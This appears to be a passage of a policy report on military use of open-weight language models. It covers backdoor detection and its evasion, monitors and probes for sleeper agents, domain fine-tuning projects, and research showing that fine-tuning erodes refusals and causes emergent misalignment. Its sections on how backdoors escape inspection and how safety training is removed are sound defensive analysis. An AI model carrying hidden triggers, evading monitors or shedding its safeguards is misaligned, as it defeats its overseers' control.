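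Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorization in a backdoored model they trained themselves. Their own method doesn't depend on memorization. They train a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never set off a backdoor, so the trusted model doesn't learn it, and the two models diverge on prompts close to the trigger.

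The method produces a ranked list of suspicious topics for a person to examine. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on four backdoored models made by other researchers, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. It also worked on political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.16. These scores may overstate how well the method would work for a ministry, because the team added a few topics close to the triggers by hand and a ministry wouldn't know which ones to add.

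*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model with its original and with a few clean fine-tuned versions, looking for words to which the early layers have become unusually sensitive. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models of fewer than 400 million parameters. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models at first, and none after Khilar corrected for differences in how they had been trained. But when Khilar trained the models to evade the test, as an attacker who knew about it might, the method failed every time, and evasion didn't weaken the backdoor. The method also can't find a backdoor that was already in the original model, so its best use for a ministry may be to check an integrator's fine-tuning.

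A much larger US program reached similar conclusions. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years funding teams to find such backdoors, which it calls Trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that statistical analysis of weights works best on small models and gets significantly worse on large ones. Searching for the trigger holds up better as models grow but needs much more computing. The report describes large language models as a "security crisis" because the number of possible inputs is so large. The program also found "natural" Trojans, accidental shortcuts such as associating cows with grass, so an alarm doesn't prove sabotage. An adversary can still exploit these shortcuts like planted Trojans.

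Engineers who find a backdoor may not be able to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language after a trigger and found that the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the response. Even after Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed a trigger, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. A ministry that finds a backdoor would do better to replace the model than to try to repair it.

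Some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice. Khilar cites proofs that a person who constructs a network's weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal. The proofs cover particular kinds of networks, not large language models, and do not apply to an attacker who can only poison training data. But a hostile developer has roughly the control over the weights that the proofs assume, so passing these tests is no substitute for knowing who made the model.

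### Watching the model in use

Monitoring can catch a backdoor whose trigger nobody guessed. To run faster, many systems have a small draft model propose the next few words, which the main model accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses this process as an alarm, because a backdoor makes the main model's output diverge from the draft model's proposals. In its main experiments, the alarm missed at most 0.3 percent of triggered requests, though the backdoors in those tests worked almost every time. Most false alarms came from requests with short answers. The alarm may fail altogether if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, which is a reason not to use a draft model that the same developer trained on the same data.

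Another approach uses probes, simple detectors that engineers train on a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which probes scored above 99 percent at distinguishing imminent misbehavior from normal operation, but only in sleeper agents that researchers had built for the purpose.

These monitoring alarms go off when the backdoor is already active, so the system must hold back the output until someone checks it. Monitoring also misses a steady political slant, because slanted answers are normal for that model. Comparing its answers with those of an unrelated model is more likely to expose the slant.

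### Whether inspection makes open weights safer

In her Federal News Network commentary, Layton argues that military AI cannot be a black box and that closed systems may leave the armed forces using tools they do not fully understand. Open weights alone do not solve that problem, because nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code, where it is possible to find the line that checks for a password and see what happens next. The closest equivalent to source code is the training data and training code. An inspector could search the data for poisoned documents, but many developers of open-weight models keep it private.

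Having the weights allows tests that a customer of a closed model cannot run without the supplier's help. Microsoft's scanner and the methods that compare or monitor internal activity don't work on a model that the tester can reach only through an online service. A ministry with its own copy can run all of these tests and have outside experts repeat them.

A closed supplier can offer some of this if it chooses. CAISI tested the capabilities of versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, which public users cannot do. It still worked through cloud services, so it saw the models' answers but not their weights. A supplier could go further by letting cleared inspectors run a scanner on its own machines, or by opening its training records, which might reveal more about poisoning than the weights would. The ministry would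 need the supplier's consent for each of these and would have to trust that the records were complete. It should ask for this access before signing a contract. NIST reports that CAISI has agreed to support AI evaluation at the procurement stage with the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency.

Layton's argument is therefore strongest for a ministry with the specialists and computers to use its access. A ministry without them may learn more about a closed model from a cooperative supplier than about an open model whose files it cannot analyze. In either case, test results apply only to the version tested. Fine-tuning can introduce new faults, so the ministry has to repeat the tests after it adapts the model.

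## Adapting the model to military work

A model that passes every security check may still misread military language. A general chatbot asked how to keep an armored brigade supplied with "Class III and Class V" may talk about consumables and repair parts, but to the US Army those terms mean fuel and ammunition. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, give this example from their own tests. They work for the Army's Research and Analysis Center, which ran a small open model on classified networks during a large equipment experiment in 2022. The model summarized documents well but faltered on Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment.

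A ministry can close this gap by training the model further or by retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the user's question. Training costs more and is harder to undo.

### The procedure, step by step

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fullest published accounts of the training route. It describes how a project at Korea University in South Korea, funded mostly by the defense company Hanwha Systems, adapted an 8-billion-parameter model to defense work.

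**Choosing a base model.** Developers often release both a raw version of a model, which only continues text, and a finished version, which answers requests. Park and colleagues started with the raw version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Qwen is Chinese, so a US contractor could copy their method but would have to check the rules before using the same model.

**Gathering and clearing the documents.** The team collected 8,119 public US doctrine and government documents, about 126 million tokens. They split the text at section headings and removed contents pages, reference lists and near-duplicates. AI models graded 15,000 sample passages, and a smaller model trained on those grades scored the rest. The team dropped the lowest-scoring 15 percent, which left about 107 million tokens. A ministry using its own files would also need to record each document's owner, date and classification, and whether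 a newer version has replaced it.

**Developers can continue the model's original training**, next-word prediction, on military text. Park and colleagues mixed in 10 million tokens of ordinary web text to limit how much the model forgot.

Training a raw model on manuals does not teach it to answer questions about them. The team therefore had AI models write questions about each passage and answer them from the text, which produced 255,000 question-and-answer pairs from doctrine and ten years of official defense news. They trained the model on these pairs mixed with a larger set of general examples.

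**Preference training** shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same question and makes it more likely to give the better one. For the military part of this training, the team used 19,000 good answers and had another model write a subtly flawed alternative to each.

**The model should be tested on material it has not seen.** Park and colleagues held back 1,200 passages and turned them into 2,638 questions with written answers and 973 multiple-choice questions.

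| Stage | Written answers, out of 100 | Multiple choice, % correct | Average of five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 |
| After continued training | 60.7 | 78.5 | 63.0 |
| After questions and answers | 63.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 |
| After preferences | 64.5 | 86.0 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 72.3 | 92.2 | 82.0 |

The adapted model beat an unadapted Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on both defense tests, though GPT-5 scored much higher. The adapted model's general skill fell during the question-and-answer stage and then mostly recovered. Park and colleagues report a small gain in general skill, but their average for the finished model includes an instruction-following test that they did not run on the raw model. On the five tests they ran on both, the finished model scored half a point lower.

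Continued training improved the model only slightly. When the team skipped it and ran only the two later stages, the model scored 63.5 on written answers and 84.6 on multiple choice, about a point lower on each than with the full procedure. A ministry short of time could leave it out.

All of these scores probably overstate the adapted model's ability. The test questions came from the same process as its training questions, so it had been trained on that style of question and the models it was compared with had not. GPT-5 screened the questions, and another AI model graded the written answers. Five practitioners from a defense company checked 400 of the questions and accepted all of them, but their standard allowed a question to fail one criterion. Park and colleagues say the model is for research, not real operations.

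### Low-rank adapters

Park and colleagues updated every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, which takes less computing power, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added numbers called an adapter.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers. Suppose one grid, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16.8 million weights. Engineers leave W alone and train two thin grids: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a full-sized grid of corrections, and the model then uses

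adapted weights = W + B × A

usually with a scaling factor on the correction. B and A together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent of the original grid. The number 16 is the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated corrections.

The same count works for a whole model. Mistral 7B, which the US Army center used in 2024, has 32 layers with seven such grids in each. At rank 16, the adapter for one layer needs:

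- two grids of 4,096 by 4,096: 262,144 numbers
- two grids of 4,096 by 1,024: 163,840 numbers
- three grids of 4,096 by 14,336: 884,736 numbers

The adapter has 1,310,720 weights per layer and about 42 million in total, equal to 0.6 percent of the model's 7.2 billion. At 16 bits per weight, the adapter takes up 84 megabytes and the full model 14.5 gigabytes. Over a one-megabit-per-second link, a ship could receive the adapter in 11 minutes, while the full model would take 32 hours.

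Adapters matter most for large models. Training every weight commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so Reflection's Beam, with 501 billion parameters, would need about 8,000 gigabytes, or about 100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. With an adapter, the original weights stay frozen and need only enough memory to store them. Ruiz and Sell point to a variant called QLoRA, which also rounds the frozen weights and lets researchers tune 70-billion-parameter models on consumer graphics cards with little loss of quality.

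Training an adapter adds less new knowledge to a model than full training can, so it is better suited to changing the model's style or format than to teaching it the contents of a thousand manuals. There is little military evidence on this, because the Army center and the Korean team both had models small enough to train in full.

### When retrieval alone is enough

A retrieval system splits documents into passages and indexes them by words, meaning, or both. When a user asks a question, the system finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. The model can then answer from the text and cite it, and the user can check the citation. When a manual goes out of date, the operator only has to replace its file.

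Retrieval should be enough for tasks where the answer is written down and the model can understand the text it retrieves, such as looking up a torque setting, quoting a regulation or summarizing a report. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, gave Microsoft's Copilot a handbook and a mission report to summarize, and by their own informal judgment it did well without any military tuning. It was less consistent when they asked for ideas, and it gave different suggestions when they repeated a conversation on another day.

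Training is more useful when the search finds the right material but the model still gets the answer wrong, for instance because it misreads "Class V". It also helps when the model has to write in a fixed house style, or when it refuses lawful requests, which retrieved documents can't reliably fix. Training may also help on devices with too little memory for long prompts.

A ministry should therefore try the untuned model with a good search system first, and tune it only if its own tests show that this setup falls short. The published projects are little help with that decision, because their main results don't compare a tuned model with an untuned one that can search. Ruiz and Sell listed tests of retrieval as future work.

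### TRACLM: three models in about a year

The Army center's TRACLM models are no longer current, but the effect of each change is unusually well documented. The center downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, totaling about 80 million tokens, and trained the models using computers at the Naval Postgraduate School.

| Version | Starting model | Training material | Time and chips | Army test bank, % | Average of seven tests, % |
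|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | RedPajama, 3 billion parameters | Raw doctrine | 18 hours, 16 chips | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| v2 | Llama 2, 7 billion | Cleaned doctrine, then 52,000 general questions and answers | 8 hours, 8 chips | 57.7 | 52.2 |
| v3 | Mistral, 7 billion | 500,000 Army questions and answers with 300,000 general ones | 26 hours, 4 chips | 69.9 | 69.2 |

The first version could not reliably follow instructions. The second could, but it struggled with follow-up questions, which the team blamed on having too few training questions and none about the Army. For the third, Mixtral, a larger open model, turned the doctrine into questions and answers, and the program skipped a passage after ten failed attempts.

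To measure progress, the center built a set of tests called MilBench. Its Army test bank has 577 multiple-choice questions from West Point and the Army's staff college. Four other tests, with 10,000 items each, check whether a model can fill in a missing word, judge whether one sentence follows another, recognize a paraphrase, or decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The average in the table also includes two public tests of general knowledge and truthfulness.

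Military training explains only part of the rise from 36 to 69 percent, because each version also began with a better model. A fairer comparison is between v3 and Mistral's own instruction-following model, which scored 60.8 percent on the Army test bank. By that comparison, the Army's training added about nine points.

Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters and no Army training, scored 72.9 percent on the same test bank. Its lead over TRACLM-v3 is about 17 questions, which could be chance. It could also reflect leaked answers, because the center took its staff-college questions from online study guides that may have been in Meta's training data. Even so, a free general-purpose model had matched months of specialized work on the test most like an officer's exam. TRACLM-v3's largest lead over Llama 3 was in judging whether one sentence follows another in Army prose, at 85.6 percent to 59.5.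 It also led by 14 points on the public test of truthfulness and by ten in judging whether two Army sentences mean the same thing. The two Army tasks are quite different from giving good advice.

Ruiz and Sell also acknowledge that the model could handle only 4,096 tokens at once, about 3,000 words, and that it made up more information as it approached that limit. It sometimes claimed that OpenAI had made it, because nobody had removed such statements from the general training examples.

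### Defense Llama

Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, announced a military version of Llama on the same day in November 2024 that Meta opened the model to national-security users. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the company tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies that align with the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. The company did not say how much material it used or give any test scores.

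Refusals were a large part of Scale AI's motive for building Defense Llama. Dan Tadross, who ran Scale's federal work, said that ordinary models had refused questions about war planning even on secure networks, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). He described an officer in an exercise who slams the laptop shut after getting the answer "seek a diplomatic solution." Scale trained the model on example answers, then used human feedback to make it write in the style that the intelligence agencies prescribe. Tadross said some combatant commands were already using it, but he would not name them.

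The company's website showed Defense Llama answering a question about which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a concrete building with little collateral damage. The Intercept (2024) shared the example with munitions and targeting specialists, who found it useless or worse. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, pointed out that the answer included a 500-pound penetrating bomb, which the United States does not have. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs a weapons research firm, also objected to the question because it assumed a type of bomb and an aircraft without saying what the building was or where it stood.

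Scale replied that the picture was a hypothetical marketing example and did not represent what the deployed model produces. It later added the caption "for demo purposes only". That is a fair defense of the product, and DefenseScoop saw a live demonstration in which a similar question got a longer reply that mentioned the target's hardness and its distance from civilians. But outsiders have only the advertisement and a demonstration that the company chose, and neither shows how accurate the model is.

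Training that rewards a model for answering military questions can also teach it to answer questions that lack essential facts. The specialists criticized a reply in which the model named a bomb without first asking about the building, a question a competent weapons officer would have asked. Jenzen-Jones thought the reply most dangerous for a user without weapons expertise, who would be less likely to doubt a wrong specification. Tests should therefore include questions with essential facts missing, and give credit only if the model asks for those facts.

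Government users can use Defense Llama only through Scale's own platform, Donovan, in controlled government environments. Anyone can download Llama 3, but an agency that left Scale might lose the tuned version unless its contract said otherwise.

### EdgeRunner 20B

EdgeRunner AI built its model, which runs on a laptop, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. FitzGerald and colleagues trained it on 1.6 million question-and-answer records made from military documents and websites. One AI model summarized each document, a second wrote questions and answers from parts of the document, and a third passed, repaired or rejected each pair.

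The company also wrote its own tests. Three Army officers with more than 45 years' combined experience checked three of the four sets, and a former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth without AI help. Another AI model graded the answers. The table, calculated from the company's published figures, shows the tuned model's errors relative to GPT-5's at the same level of reasoning effort. Differences in bold are larger than chance would readily explain.

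| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | 5% fewer | 27% fewer | **35% fewer** |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 8% fewer | 32% more | **69% more** |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 24% more | 39% more | 9% fewer |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | **5% more** | **5% fewer** | **5% fewer** |

The medical results give reason to doubt that EdgeRunner's model matches GPT-5 in every specialty. GPT-5 made fewer medical errors when it reasoned for longer, but EdgeRunner's model seemed to make more, so a medic who chose its longest reasoning setting might get its worst advice.

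These results come from the company that sells the model. The main military results compare the tuned model with GPT-5 but not with untuned gpt-oss-20b, so they do not show how much the tuning helped. Some of the model's knowledge of doctrine may come from OpenAI's original training.

### New projects in 2026

The Army has since moved from building one model to organizing a supply of models. Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence) grew out of an exercise the Secretary of the Army held with AI specialists in September 2025. *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA* (Song, 2026) lists the project's first three problems as the Army's internal business processes, delivering models to tactical units, and the supply chain for Army factories and depots. In *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026), the U.S. Army announced the launch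 in March and promised practical tools built with technology companies.

Team Black's work is the closest to this subject. According to ExecutiveGov, it is creating a "model armory" to supply models for use anywhere from central data centers to the front, including places where an enemy has cut communications. If the armory keeps tested models from several developers, units could switch between them more easily. There is little independent evidence yet of how well the armory works. One partner, webAI (2026), advertises its part in the project as bringing "sovereign AI" to the tactical edge. A webAI executive told Defense One that military organizations want control over the model, the data and the infrastructure. He may well be right, but his company has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells that kind of control.

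Smack Technologies raised $32 million in early 2026 to build what it calls a frontier lab for national security. It is developing chatbot-like products trained on military intelligence and operators' experience, and another set of products for remote battlefields. Co-founder Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, argues that doctrine manuals leave out what experienced people know about combat, and that "there is no training set for World War Three". He also says general models cannot work out which munitions and sensors have to be where, second by second, across a large operation.

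Defense One reports no outside test of Smack's products and does not say which model the company started from, so Markoff's claims are still a founder's pitch. His first argument is persuasive anyway, and it counts against TRACLM and SALUTE, which were trained mostly on published documents. His second may call for a different remedy, because conventional scheduling software already handles timing problems of that kind. A language model could pass the calculation to that software instead of learning to do it from examples.

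### How adaptation fails

A high score on a doctrine quiz is weak evidence of performance in the field. TRACLM, EdgeRunner and SALUTE were all tested on questions whose answers were in a document, and MilBench accepted only multiple-choice answers. Real staff work starts from incomplete reports, and the hard part is deciding what matters. Another Army account, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, notes that AI at the front is only as good as the data it can take in and interpret. A more convincing test would have officers do the same planning task with and without the model, then have graders count the errors without knowing which plans were made with it.

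Careless training can damage a model's general skill. EdgeRunner made over 40 training runs and got its best results by changing the weights in very small steps. In one run it made the steps ten times larger, used smaller batches and added AI-written reasoning to the examples. Errors more than doubled on the general military set and rose sixfold on the infantry set. The final model did much better and was clearly worse than the original in only one of 18 comparisons on general tests, about as many as chance alone would produce. In that comparison, on school-level mathematics at low reasoning effort, it made 29 percent more errors. SALUTE's finished model follows instructions less reliably than Alibaba's finished Qwen3-8B, scoring 71 on a test of this skill compared with 76. For a staff assistant, that could cancel some of the gain in military knowledge. Tuning can also weaken a model's safety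 training.

Doctrine also goes out of date. Once a model has been trained on an old manual, nobody can delete the manual from its weights like a file, and the model may keep quoting a procedure that the army has abandoned. News is a bigger problem, because SALUTE's ten years of articles could lead a model to describe an old deployment as current. The tests may be outdated too, since the staff-college questions in MilBench were already out of date when the center collected them, and a model that has learned the new rule could lose marks for it. For information that changes, retrieval from a maintained library is much safer than training.

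Training on classified material causes a more lasting problem. A model can repeat passages from its training data, so a cautious security officer would treat weights trained on secret documents as secret. The ministry could not move those weights to an unclassified network, give them to most contractors or share them freely with allies. If a wrongly marked document got into the training set, the safe remedy would be to retrain without it from an earlier copy of the model. A tuned model also gives every user access to whatever it learned in training, whereas a retrieval system can check each user's clearance before opening a file.

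The Army center avoided most of this by training only on public documents. Ruiz and Sell still warn of classification by compilation, in which harmless facts reveal a secret when combined, and language models are good at combining facts. A sensible arrangement is to train on unclassified doctrine, so that the weights can be moved between systems, and to keep secrets in the document library. If training on secrets is unavoidable, the results can go in a separate adapter for each classification level. The base model can then still be moved freely, but any computer that loads an adapter has to meet the security standard for that adapter's level.

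### Keeping up with new models

An adaptation is specific to one base model. When a better base model comes out, the ministry can reuse some of its adaptation work but has to repeat the rest.

| Item | Use with a new base model |
|---|---|
| Cleared documents | Reusable, after an update |
| Questions and answers | Reusable, after removing outdated ones |
| Held-out tests | Reusable, if no developer has trained on them |
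| Document search index | Usually reusable, because a separate program does the searching |
| Adapter or tuned weights | Must be made again |
| Training settings | A starting point that needs new trials |
| Security and safety checks | Must be repeated |

Computing is a small part of the cost of adapting models of this size. TRACLM-v3 took about 72 hours on four chips, including the time needed to write its questions, which would cost roughly $600 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Forty trials, as many as EdgeRunner made, would cost about $23,000. If a refresh also takes four specialists three months, at $200,000 a year each, their time adds $200,000, for a total of about $223,000.

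If the ministry refreshes the model every 18 months, it pays around $150,000 a year, or $1.5 million for ten adaptations. The staffing figures are guesses, and the estimate leaves out servers, formal security approval and any integrator's profit. It also applies only to models that fit on a few chips, and a model as large as Beam would cost far more to train. Still, the estimate suggests that the scarce resource is a small team with both technical skill and security clearances. A ministry that loses that team will depend on an integrator, even if it owns all the model files.

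Some ministries will put off retuning on a newer base model, because a tuned model that people have learned to use is hard to replace. Scale AI's undated product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, describes the company's custom defense models as built on Llama 3, which Meta has replaced several times since 2024. Before paying to retune, a ministry can run its existing tests on the new base model, untuned but with document search. If the new model matches the old tuned one, as Llama 3 matched TRACLM-v3 on the Army test bank, the ministry can skip the training.

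## Setting limits on use when the lab no longer can

A ministry that runs its own copy of a model becomes responsible for preventing its misuse. The developer of a closed model does part of this work for its customers through the model's training, the software around it and the contract. A ministry that switches to weights it holds itself still gets the safeguards trained into the model, but it loses those in the developer's software and contract.

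### Safeguards that come with a closed service

Developers train models to decline some requests. A closed service usually adds filters, also called classifiers, which check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. These are often smaller models that sort text into allowed and forbidden categories. The developer can also monitor use, correct faults, cut off a customer and enforce its contract.

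| Safeguard in a closed service | When a ministry runs its own copy | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Stay in the weights, but further training can weaken them | The ministry's own training examples and tests of what the model should decline |
| Filters on requests and answers | Vanish, unless the developer releases a filter too | A filter that the ministry runs and adjusts to its own rules |
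| Monitoring by the developer | Vanishes | Logs that inspectors outside the users' chain of command can read |
| Patches and new versions | Stop arriving automatically | A team that follows new attacks and updates the filter, the software or the model |
| Suspension of access | Vanishes | An official with the authority and the means to switch the system off |
| Contract terms | Vanish, though a licence may forbid some uses | Law, ministry regulations and orders |

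Filters are the easiest of these to replace. Meta has released the weights of Llama Guard, a family of filter models, and a ministry can adapt such a filter to military work. A filter built for the public might block a supply officer's routine question about ammunition.

A ministry can copy a lab's filters and logs with ordinary engineering, but suspension is harder to replace because it relies on the lab's independence from the customer. A lab that cuts off a customer may lose revenue, but it doesn't report to that customer. An officer who switches off a general's planning tool probably answers to the same superiors as the general. The ministry can only reproduce the lab's independence through law and organization.

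The ministry also loses a source of information about faults. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the contracts Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 all provide for the lab and the department to exchange data. A lab with many customers can learn of a failure from one and correct it for all, but a ministry with its own copy learns of failures only from its own users and from whatever other owners publish.

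### OpenAI's cloud-only term

OpenAI keeps much more control over the models it supplies to the Pentagon's classified networks. It reached its agreement on February 27, 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

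OpenAI says it runs and updates the filters itself, keeps cleared engineers and safety researchers involved, and will not supply a model without safety training. It could also end the contract if the government broke the terms. By this account, OpenAI has far more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, where Anthropic could not read or block prompts.

The agreement also limits the models to the cloud, so they run in data centers and never on devices in the field. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security lead, argued on X that autonomous systems need a model on board. Defense One quotes her as saying the limit ensures that OpenAI's models "cannot be integrated directly into weapons systems, sensors, or other operational hardware".

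This argument works well for weapons that have to operate without a link. A drone with a jammed radio can't send images to a data center and wait for instructions, and the Pentagon has no weights from OpenAI's closed models to put on board. The argument is weaker if the link is reliable, because other software could pass a cloud model's answers to the weapon. The cloud-only term also restricts where a model runs more than what it does, so a model in a data center can help choose targets for weapons that carry no AI. In its July 2026 principles for national-security work, OpenAI does not rule out targeting-related uses, though it calls for closer scrutiny of systems that automate substantial parts of the process.

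Open-weight models, including OpenAI's own, have no such barrier. gpt-oss-20b fits on a laptop and gpt-oss-120b on a vehicle's computer, and the licence for both permits any lawful use. An engineer could build either one into a weapon without telling OpenAI. Language models are not an obvious choice for steering a drone, though. Some weapons that no AI lab's terms govern have also worked without human direction for decades. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun from the 1980s that defends ships against missiles.

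The contract also restricts less than OpenAI's summary suggests. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still reported in late November that OpenAI bars the military from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The clause OpenAI published forbids this only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so it might forbid less if the department relaxed its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The published wording only partly supports that reply. A sentence about testing cites the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the sentence about human control gives no date.

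### Why military developers want fewer refusals

A model made for the public may decline to discuss explosives with a bomb-disposal technician or an enemy's missiles with an intelligence analyst. Military developers reduce such refusals because they block legitimate work. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote a test set of realistic questions that current models were likely to refuse. The project also built two others.

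These tests are better suited to showing that a model refuses too much than that it refuses too little. The developers removed questions about illegal activities from one set, which makes sense for counting needless refusals, but a model that helps with anything would get a perfect score on it. A ministry using such tests also needs a set of unlawful requests to check whether the model still declines them.

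The Pentagon has also sought fewer refusals from a closed lab. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published a contract document containing a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then hours later told it to disregard the confirmation. Whichever account is right, the department had to negotiate with OpenAI over the request, whereas it can retrain an open-weight model without asking anyone, unless the licence protects the model's safety measures.

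### How fine-tuning weakens safety training

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat both became more willing to follow harmful requests after being trained on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo varied between categories of harm, so a model that still refuses one kind of request may have started to accept another.

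*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations for why further training on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or its effects may depend on a small share of the weights. The model may also drift back toward what it learned in its original training, which used far more text. Screening the new data for harmful examples offers limited protection because harmless ones pass the screen.

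The effect can be large even with very little training. Some of the experiments in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) used only 100 ordinary examples, and in one setting the trained model complied with 83 percent of the harmful requests on a standard test. Choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with the earlier safety training lowered the figure to 54.2 percent, but even with this selection it stayed above 52 percent in every setting tested.

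EdgeRunner and the Korean team trained their military models on far more material than this. They did not necessarily do proportionally more damage, since the mix of examples and the size of each training step also matter, but no ministry should assume its own project is too small to affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that safety scores become less consistent after fine-tuning, so a single run of a safety test may mislead. It also cites work in which training a model to reason at length raised safety risks even more.

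In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training models to write insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Training on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent and lowered the model's score on a test of honesty from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran cut the misaligned share by about half at best, to 20.8 percent.

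Prevention during training has worked better in at least one case. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 27.7 percent of a fine-tuned model's 2,100 answers were misaligned. When the researchers blocked a pattern of internal activity associated with the misbehavior throughout fine-tuning, none of the answers were misaligned. Blocking a random pattern of the same size left the rate at 27.5 percent. An owner of the weights can try this, whereas a customer of a closed model would need the developer to do it. But the researchers knew which misbehavior to expect, and a ministry may not know which pattern to block.

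*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reason for this spread is still disputed, and that even an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, can cause it. Training a small adapter instead of all the weights therefore doesn't guarantee safety. The paper also compares each harmful set of training examples with a matched harmless set, which helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of training in general. A ministry could do the same with its military data. None of these experiments used military material, so nobody knows whether examples about targeting or offensive cyber operations would have the same effect. Cyber commands have the most reason to check, because training on insecure code first produced the effect.

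Developers are also looking for safety training that resists removal. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls the approach promising but at an early stage. Some models have withstood thousands of steps of further training, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that this much training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. As of August 2026, it identified only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Results are hard to compare because research groups use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to make results comparable by running nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models under common rules.

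A ministry could cause the same failures through routine engineering. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes that a downstream user can make. These include quantization, which rounds the model's weights, so the ministry should test the quantized copy it will use. Training that makes a developer's refusals hard to remove would help a ministry that wants to keep them, but it could obstruct one that has a lawful reason to change them.

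### Who should set the limits

The case for public limits rests on accountability. In the Schneier on Security essay, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the Pentagon should make itself as capable as the law allows. They say a public that objects to AI surveillance or autonomous weapons should pass laws against them rather than rely on one company being more moral than another. OpenAI accepts much of this argument. It concedes in its principles that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body", and in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) it supports legislation on some of the highest-risk military uses.

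The opposing case concerns a government that breaks the law or changes it to keep itself in power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People seizing power have needed soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse orders. If AI systems do the same work and obey whoever controls them, a very small group could seize power without persuading anyone else to help. Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse. In its principles, OpenAI makes the milder argument that powerful AI in any government's hands risks concentrating power, and says it will not support using such AI to get around elections or required oversight.

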